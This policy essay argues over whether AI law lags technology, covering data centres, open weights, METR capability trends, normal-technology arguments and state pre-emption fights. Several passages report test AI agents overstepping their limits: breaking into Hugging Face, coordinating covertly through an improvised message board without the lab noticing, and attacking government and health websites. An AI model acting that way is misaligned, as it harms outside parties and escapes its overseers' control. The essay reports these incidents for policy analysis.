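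Germany's nuclear phase-out, wise or not, is also strong evidence that a determined government can control an entrenched technology. Nuclear power was one of Collingridge's examples of an inflexible technology, and in 2010 it supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

### How entrenched is AI?

AI is becoming entrenched in several ways at once. Some make rules harder to impose, while others may make a particular kind of control permanently impossible.

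#### Data centres

Technology companies are spending heavily on the buildings and chips that AI runs on. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to make capital investments of about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected $175 billion to $185 billion. Much of this was for AI. Meta also brought in outside investors in October 2025, when it set up a $27 billion joint venture with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data centre in Louisiana. Torreggiani and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030.

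This raises the cost of any rule that would leave the machines idle, because lenders, power companies and local governments would lose money along with the owners. It matters less for rules about how companies train or test a model, since the same chips can do other work. Chips also go out of date within years, while a road or dam can last for generations, so companies must regularly decide whether to invest again.

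Large data centres may make AI easier to control, because they are hard to hide and need a great deal of electricity. Chesterman notes that states still have formidable powers over infrastructure and companies. Governments can inspect a building or cut off its electricity. AI would be much harder to control if developers could train frontier models on ordinary home computers.

#### Political spending

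AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It is a super PAC, a US political group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its first target, named that November, was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill on frontier AI safety.

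Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill the next month, but only after negotiating changes that cut its fines and brought it closer to California's SB 53. Organised opposition didn't prevent a law but may have helped weaken it. It is hard to say how much the money mattered, because companies also lobbied and Hochul had her own reasons to want rules that matched California's. Chesterman sees a wider pattern in which technology companies accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal.

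The industry is also divided, as the car and lead industries were in the 1970s. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Companies may back a rule because they believe in it or because it would burden their competitors more, but either way their support makes it easier to pass. Political spending makes control harder, but a legislature can still act when enough voters or rival companies want it to.

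#### Published model weights

Publishing a model's weights does remove one form of control, the power to recall the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order affected the app much as the authority's earlier action had affected ChatGPT, but people could still download the weights. Microsoft had already begun offering R1 on its own cloud service, and in February the American company Perplexity released a version it had altered to remove Chinese censorship.

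Even DeepSeek couldn't have withdrawn R1 by then. A developer also can't prevent others from retraining a published model to ignore its safety rules. Parson saw a similar problem in gene-editing kits that cost about $200. He thought that once such tools reach thousands of hobbyists, a society that hasn't already intervened can only hope for the best.

Governments keep some control over a model after it is published. They can still punish harmful uses, regulate companies that offer the model to the public, and set tests that the next model must pass before release. These measures work reasonably well against a bank that uses a biased model to assess borrowers, because officials know where to find the bank, but they work badly against a criminal using a private copy. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them at full strength.

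#### Reliance on AI agents

Torreggiani and colleagues cite a Microsoft estimate that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population uses AI. This figure measures how widely AI is used, not how much people depend on it. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe could easily stop, while a company whose agents maintain its software might find it very hard to.

Even light attachment can make withdrawal difficult. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were fond of the older model and complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, when only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Although the first attempt angered customers, OpenAI could still switch the model off throughout.

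Agents could create deeper dependence than chatbots because they do the work themselves, while chatbots mostly advise. If a company replaces its programmers with agents, it may eventually have nobody who understands its systems well enough to run them without AI. A regulator that then ordered the developer to suspend the agents could disrupt the company's customers as well as the company. There is still little evidence of how many organisations have reached this point. Measuring how entrenched agents are would require finding out how long their users could manage without them.

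The most serious recent failures of control came from undetected behaviour rather than wide use. In July 2026, agents in an internal security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Torreggiani and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board. The agents first opened unauthorised channels in May, but OpenAI noticed only in mid-July, after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. No customer depended on the agents, and OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time if it had known what they were doing.

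Reliance on agents therefore makes control harder, and how much harder depends partly on choices that users make now. A hospital can obey an order to suspend its agents if it keeps staff who can do the work by hand and practises working without the agents for a day. If those skills have disappeared, it may have to ask the regulator for an exemption.

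## Is AI law really too slow, and compared with what?

The idea of a pacing problem assumes that law and technology each move at a single speed. In AI, at least four things happen at different rates: capabilities grow, people adopt the technology, harms appear, and legislators, regulators and courts respond. Whether a law counts as late depends on which of the first three it is measured against.

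### How fast is capability growing?

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and checks which tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

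At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. During the three years a bill might take to pass and come into force, it would double ten times, which is roughly thousandfold growth. Even the nine months China took to issue new rules after ChatGPT would span two and a half doublings. No legislature could keep up, so falling behind isn't evidence that any particular legislature is slow.

The law may not need to keep up either. A ban on making fake nude images of real people needs no amendment when the images get better. New capabilities cause problems for a rule when they undermine an assumption it relies on, as reasoning models did with the EU's training-compute threshold.

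The time horizon is also a limited measure of how well models can do people's jobs. It is based on a 50% success rate, which is too unreliable for most jobs, and on tasks with checkable answers, which are only part of anyone's work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and reward.

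In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data on everyday work inside AI companies. He reports that, at 80 per cent reliability, the horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures for the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap means that real work lags the benchmarks by about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the lag longer.

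Statistical errors matter less for the timing of law. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Even if the time horizon measures capability well, it doesn't measure how many people use AI or are harmed by it.

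### The same law can be early and late

In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces placed on other women's bodies. Making them took some skill, but by October 2023, pupils at schools in New Jersey and Texas were using simple software to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Virginia changed its law to cover such images in July 2019. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish them without consent, became law in May 2025.

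Officials can sometimes act much faster under an existing law. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 statute on calls with an "artificial" voice covered AI-generated voices.

| Start of the comparison | Legal response | Gap |
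|---|---|---|
| First victims of fake videos, late 2017 | Virginia's statute | Under 2 years |
| First victims of fake videos, late 2017 | Take It Down Act | About 7½ years |
| Spread to schools, October 2023 | Take It Down Act | 19 months |
| Cloned-voice calls, January 2024 | Ruling on the 1991 statute | 18 days |

Congress was very late if we count from the first harm, but fairly quick if we count from the spread to schools. Virginia acted almost six years before Congress, so the speed of the technology can't explain most of the federal delay.

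Faster legislation would not fix every delay. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, distinguishes governance's lag behind technology from two other delays: research on AI safety is falling behind AI capabilities, and technical standards take too long to write. One expert it quotes complained that an international standard on managing AI risk had taken four to five years. A legislature that passed a safety law tomorrow would still have to wait for the tests and standards companies need to comply.

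### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest argument that the speed of diffusion is the one to watch. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and people deciding to use those products, and argue that each step has its own speed limit.

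An AI system can't learn quickly by trial and error where mistakes do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, but the process took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for a real road. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so a developer can't simply train a model on it.

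Organisations then have to change how they work to suit the new tool. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Chatbots look like an exception. About 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers cost far more, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend using AI.

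"AI as Normal Technology" argues that slow diffusion gives institutions time to respond, because AI does most of its good and harm when people deploy it, not while a company is developing it. Deployment happens sector by sector, and most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply with or without AI. The paper's model case is self-driving cars. Officials set standards, gathered evidence and could revoke a company's licence, as they did with Cruise, which then fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. Existing law also slows diffusion, which gives lawmakers some of the time they need to write new rules.

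Narayanan and Kapoor call the law's slow pace a problem even if diffusion never speeds up. They criticise regulators for acting slowly on social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause. They also say that safety regulation would become harder if people adopted AI too rapidly for regulators to intervene in time. As of April 2025, they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks.

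Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on how little anyone can predict. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, this means that safety laws written now for much more advanced AI would aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, with transparency rules and evidence-gathering as each use of AI spreads.

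In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience against catastrophic risks, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not the customer used AI. They think drastic measures designed for uncontrollable AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, partly because such measures would concentrate power over it.

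Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody foresaw. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view on jobs but not on safety. They acknowledge that slow diffusion offers no protection against an attacker, who "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

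For misuse, their case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They doubt that restricting the release of models would achieve much, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and widely available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could make such restrictions ineffective.

That estimate of a few months also weakens the case for their own remedy, resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals and schools. They describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, ordinary policymaking may come too late to address misuse, even if it has decades to address the effects on jobs.

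### Harm before diffusion

AI research is a consequential task, and AI has spread through it quickly. A developer can use a new model on the day it works, without finding customers or getting a regulator's approval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and adds that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

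Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), judging that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason to distrust that extrapolation.

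The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to account for, because the agents harmed an outside company even though no customer had adopted them. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) lists the incident among the triggers of a month in which safety concerns took over the public debate about AI, although Sinha thinks talk of escaping superintelligence gets in the way of good regulation.

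Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company running agents in a test is already deploying them, and that the ordinary security practices they recommend, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, might have prevented the break-in. That would be a reasonable answer about the remedy, but if deployment can begin inside the laboratory, slow diffusion elsewhere gives regulators no extra time to deal with it.

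In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even critics tend to agree about jobs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the framework is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The normal-technology view is therefore strongest on jobs and weakest on misuse and on accidents during development.

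### What is the law supposed to keep up with?

Some legal scholars reject the idea of a race between law and technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, whose list of legal problems Marchant cites, argued in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that "technology" is a poor target for regulation. Governments regulate to prevent injuries, protect privacy or correct market failures, and these reasons seldom depend on whether a machine is new. A more useful question is what people can do now that they couldn't before, and whether existing rules still give sensible results.

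On this approach, the number of AI statutes is a poor measure of whether law has kept up. A country may have no gap in its law despite having no AI statute, or may pass a long one that misses the problem that matters. Proposals, at least, are plentiful. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) accept that there is a pacing problem, but they built a tool for scoring AI bills because policymakers have more proposals than they can easily compare.

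In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones questions the idea that law trails behind technology, which assumes that technology develops by itself and lawmakers then react. She argues that law also shapes technology, and that people decide what a technology means before they decide how to govern it. American exhaust limits, for example, created a market for unleaded petrol. Similarly, a company choosing training data for a model has to think about copyright long before any legislature passes an AI law.

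Much general law applied to AI from the start. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in April 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The following year the commission used its general power over deceptive business practices against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

Negligence and discrimination law have worked too. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim under a 1967 age discrimination law. US officials had accused it of using software that automatically rejected female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants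 aged 60 or over.

Each of these cases involved a familiar kind of wrong and a company that officials or a customer could identify. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to address under existing law. The main US computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but a court would have to decide what precautions a careful developer of agents takes, with few earlier cases to guide it. General law also seldom requires a company to disclose a danger before anyone has been hurt. It can therefore apply promptly to a familiar wrong committed with AI and still leave a gap where the danger is new.

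### Slow by design

Some of the delay in making law is deliberate. A US federal statute normally needs the agreement of two chambers and the president. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *Federalist* No. 73 (1788) by arguing that stopping a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. Requiring repeated approval can stop most bills even when each body approves most of them. If five bodies each independently approve four out of five bills, only about a third of the bills pass all five.

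*INS v. Chadha* (1983) shows what the slower process of passing a statute protects. Congress had allowed either chamber, acting alone, to overrule immigration officials. The House of Representatives used this power against Jagdish Chadha, a student whom officials had allowed to stay in the country, without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court struck the power down, writing that "convenience and efficiency are not the primary objectives" of democratic government. If Congress had needed to pass a full statute, Chadha's supporters would have had several chances to object.

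Delay can also improve a law. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. In contrast, Congress passed the Patriot Act within about six weeks of the attacks of September 2001, and in 2006 it made most of the Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent.

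People may also accept a rule they dislike if they had a say in making it. But fair procedure is only one source of consent. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan asks whether legitimacy comes from "procedures or competence". A legislature that deliberates fairly for ten years while people are being hurt may still lose public trust.

Vetoes can block bad laws, but they also protect bad laws already passed, because repeal has to go through the same chambers. In the worked example, vetoes would raise both the chance that a needless rule stays and the chance that a needed rule fails. When those chances were equal, acting now always led to smaller losses, so a constitution with many vetoes is not by itself a reason to wait.

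Too many vetoes can also defeat their own purpose, because a president may respond to a stuck Congress by acting alone, without public deliberation or consent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that American government has accumulated so many vetoes over the decades that unilateral executive action looks like the only way to get anything done. They cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of official control over AI.

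Vetoes slow a bill only if somebody wants to use them. In March 2020 the Senate passed a pandemic relief bill worth about $2 trillion by 96 votes to 0, and it became law two days later. So disagreement about what a law should do may delay it, as may slow procedure and missing facts. Faster procedure can't settle a disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but it would let whichever side held power write its view into law.

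## How do optimists about AI risk argue for waiting?

Optimists about AI risk, who expect its harms to be gradual and correctable, give three reasons for not legislating yet that public debate often mixes together. The first is that slow law leaves people free to experiment. The second is that rules against speculative harms lock in mistaken assumptions and protect established companies. The third is that governments should legislate, but only once they understand the risks. These reasons support different policies, since someone convinced only by the third would expect to support a law eventually, while someone convinced by the first may never want one.

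### Slow law leaves room for experiment

Downes and Thierer see law's lag as largely a benefit. Thierer calls the alternative to precaution "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try out a new technology without asking anyone first. One premise of the argument is that nobody can tell in advance which uses of a technology will be valuable, so people have to try many. Another is that most mistakes will be small enough for people to adapt to or for courts to deal with afterwards. A law that required permission would stop good experiments along with bad ones. On this view, legislators should not rush to close the gap between technology and law.

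In a 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front, Thierer predicts that society will keep adapting and "muddle through", as it has before. Lindblom used the phrase to describe how governments make policy, but Thierer applies it to how society as a whole copes with new technology, which leaves legislators with much less to do.

Supporters of waiting often point to the American internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration recommended leaving online commerce mostly to private companies, and American firms came to dominate it. Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should keep out "European-style regulation", citing reports on Europe's small share of the technology industry. But Europe also has less venture capital and many separate national markets, so regulation can't explain the whole difference. Congress also legislated early. In 1996 it passed Section 230, which protects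 websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. That law gave companies room to experiment, but Congress wrote it before most Americans had been online, and it is still in force thirty years later.

The argument's main weakness is its assumption that mistakes will be small relative to the benefits. Suppose a hundred firms each try a new product. Ninety-nine benefit society by $10 million each, and one does $200 million of damage before a court stops it. Society gains $790 million overall, even though the court acted late. If the bad product does $2 billion of damage instead, society loses about $1 billion. The people harmed may also have had no part in the experiment, as Hugging Face had none in OpenAI's security test.

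Thierer replies by allowing an exception. According to *The high price of regulating AI*, published by the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where he works, he has long argued that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", with targeted laws for specific abuses. This is reasonable for dangers that become visible while they are still small, but it doesn't help with dangers that become concrete only when the damage is done.

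### Rules for speculative harms

*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), by a chartered engineer who develops complex software, accepts engineering codes, safety standards and even criminal penalties where a failure has a credible technical basis, but opposes rules that depend on conjecture about what a technology will do. It argues that legislators who act before they know the scale and mechanism of a harm are likely to turn a mistaken assumption into a fixed constraint. That constraint may then prevent the testing that would have exposed the mistake, so that "uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions act to preserve the uncertainty". Meanwhile, existing industries can defend themselves, but the people who would benefit from products that don't exist yet can't. The essay concludes that governments should watch closely and act quickly on evidence.

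Legislators do sometimes fear the wrong thing. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who don't favour waiting, write in The Regulatory Review that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers.

The essay also describes a form of lock-in that outlasts the rule that caused it. Engineers design a young technology around existing constraints, and the design may survive after legislators repeal the law. For example, if a training-compute threshold led developers to build small models that reason for a long time, other companies would buy chips and write software to suit those models. Regulators could later raise the threshold in one decision, but replacing the chips and software could take years. If this happens often, the effects of a needless rule last longer than its chance of repeal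 suggests.

The claim that regulation favors established companies also has some support. Thierer's testimony quotes "paperwork favors the powerful", because firms need lawyers to get through it. But legislators can write rules that apply only to large companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, which sets duties according to a developer's size and covers only a handful of companies.

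A large company can also protect itself with a weak rule. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. If that is right, worry about incumbents is a reason to look carefully at who wrote a bill, but not necessarily to prefer having no bill.

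The incidents of 2026 raise a harder problem for anyone who wants to learn from a technology's use. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still in research, development or testing. An official who watched only products on the market would not have known about the attacks until the victims complained. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments had gone wrong.

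prof serious has an answer, because the essay doesn't rely on products in use. It proposes an "observatory" with technical experts, access to data, and reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that could change a system or restrict it. Evidence from testing could trigger action before anyone was hurt. By that standard, a break-in during a test is exactly the kind of evidence that should lead officials to act.

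But such an observatory depends on companies reporting what goes wrong, which they don't always do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* records that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian health portal. The article attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers. Even a policy of watching first probably requires an early law that makes companies disclose their failures and gives officials the power to respond, so the essay is best read as an argument about which rules should come first.

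### Legislating once the risks are understood

The British government gave the clearest official version of the third argument. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government's response to a consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, said that every country would eventually need to legislate, once it understood the risks better. The government reasoned that Britain should legislate later because a good law has to target a risk that legislators understand, research was improving their understanding, and existing regulators could cope in the meantime.

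This version fits the economics of waiting better than the other two because it included a plan for learning. In November 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But testing carries its own risks. A summary of an August 2026 event held by LawAI lists the institute, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among the organisations that had recently announced serious failures to contain AI agents.

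The 2024 response also required ministers, before imposing binding rules, to find that voluntary measures and existing legal powers weren't enough and to be confident that new rules wouldn't unduly hold back innovation or competition. They could therefore have understood a risk well and still declined to legislate.

An obvious objection is that legislating "once we understand the risks" sets no deadline. Research may raise new questions about AI as it answers old ones, and a government that wants to avoid legislating can keep commissioning studies. Defenders can reply that the alternative is to guess, and that a government can set its conditions in advance so that voters can check whether ministers have kept to them. The 2024 conditions partly did this, but nearly all of them depended on ministers' own judgement.

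Later events support the objection. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no bill followed. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that we could be near a tipping point where AI improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Yet he indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

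Britain is still waiting, but for a different reason. Sunak's ministers were waiting to learn more, whereas Burnham already thinks the danger may be close and is waiting for other governments. This is defensible, because a dangerous model built abroad could harm Britain whatever British law says. But if Britain is waiting for other governments, more research won't end the wait.

### If law can never catch up, what is the wait for?

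In the 2018 post, Thierer quotes the scholar Konstantinos Stylianou, who thinks technology moves so powerfully that it is "almost impossible for traditional legislation to catch up". If so, a law passed in 2030 will fit the AI of 2030 as badly as a law passed today fits today's. Waiting would then allow whatever harm occurs in the meantime without producing a better law. Supporters of permissionless innovation use the claim that law never catches up to discourage legislation, but it also undermines the British case for legislating later.

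Part of the conflict disappears if we separate knowledge of the technology from knowledge of the harm. The exhaust limits of 1970 came late but drew on what scientists had learned about smog, and that knowledge stayed useful as engines changed. Waiting can improve a rule about a harm, such as fraud or discrimination, that stays much the same while the technology changes. It helps much less with a rule that depends on how developers currently build AI.

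Thierer instead rejects the idea that society is powerless over technology. He expects governments to rely more on "soft law", such as guidelines and voluntary codes, which officials can revise without a vote in the legislature. This makes his position consistent, but it is now an argument for governing AI mostly without statutes, however much people learn about it, rather than an argument for waiting.

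Governments can also control AI companies without statutes. In 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order setting up what it called voluntary testing for frontier models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, complained that the scheme had quietly become compulsory and that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared for release, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. In June, Thierer and Neil Chilson, another critic of heavy regulation, objected to escalating government intervention, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as in effect formalising what the administration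 was already doing. Companies had lost some of the freedom that slow lawmaking was supposed to give them, and they still lacked the predictability of a statute.

### Is a moratorium a way of waiting?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The R Street Institute (2025) had called such a moratorium a "learning period" in comments sent to a House working group in April. The Senate removed the moratorium in July, in the 99 to 1 vote that Leicht welcomed.

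A ten-year moratorium is an odd way to keep options open. The case for waiting rests on how little anyone can foresee, yet Congress would have been deciding in 2025 that no state would need its own AI law before 2035. If that decision had proved wrong, the states could have acted only after Congress repealed it. In the worked example, waiting was attractive when the legislature could be fairly sure of passing a rule later. The moratorium would have prevented all fifty state legislatures from doing so and left the task to Congress, which often fails to agree.

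Congress also proposed nothing to replace state regulation. LawAI notes that this has precedent and isn't always wrong. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 reduced federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them instead. But Congress had regulated airlines for decades and had concluded that competition would serve passengers better. It had no such experience with AI, and the moratorium was much broader.

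The main defence of pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is that it prevents a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted a thousand AI bills introduced in just over four months of 2025. Most bills never become law, so this count overstates what companies have to obey, but even a few dozen inconsistent statutes could be expensive for a small firm. Defenders can add that letting states legislate is also hard to reverse. Once many states have passed their own laws, undoing them takes either many repeals or a federal pre-emption law, which supporters of state legislation oppose.

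The defence is strongest for rules about developing models. An article in Lawfare argues that Congress should take the lead on these rules, because a developer that trains one model for the whole country has to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. By contrast, a hospital in Ohio can follow Ohio's rules on using medical chatbots without affecting anyone in Texas. Even where a patchwork of state rules is a problem, it is a reason for one national rule rather than for no rule at all.

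Opponents of pre-emption draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Richards, a law professor, argued that states should stay free to experiment because AI is still at an early stage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar view that the speed of AI makes trying out different policies more valuable than uniformity. Thierer wants companies to experiment, and Richards wants governments to do so as well. If fifty states try different rules, a bad state rule does less damage than a bad national law, and other states can learn from it. That benefit is smaller for rules on model development, where one large state's mistake can affect everyone.

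Later proposals were shorter and came with more federal rules. After the defeat, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked Congress to temporarily pre-empt "certain" state laws while it developed a lasting national framework. On 20 March the White House included pre-emption among seven recommendations to Congress, which Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed as the way to fix the patchwork of state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were still increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned against.

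In the same month Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, published a draft bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft answered two objections to the moratorium by including an end date and setting federal requirements in place of state rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

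The draft led to the FRONTIER Act. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. One was a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. In R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), written after the Democrats won both chambers in November, Thierer expects Congress to pass no comprehensive law and the patchwork of state laws to grow.

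A three-year moratorium on AI laws could also last much longer than three years. Thierer's model for a pause on state rules is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. Congress extended that pause repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. It may have done so because it liked the results, but companies that benefit from a pause will lobby to renew it.

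### What would end the wait?

Downes's law gives no end point for waiting, because it holds that technology changes exponentially and law only incrementally, so law never catches up. Thierer's exception for a "concrete, near-term threat" does provide one, but people can disagree about what counts. The break-ins of summer 2026 were concrete and had already happened, yet they don't seem to have changed his view. On 28 September, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Someone could reject that bill and still support milder rules for testing, but in November Thierer still described the states' AI laws as "fear-based red tape".

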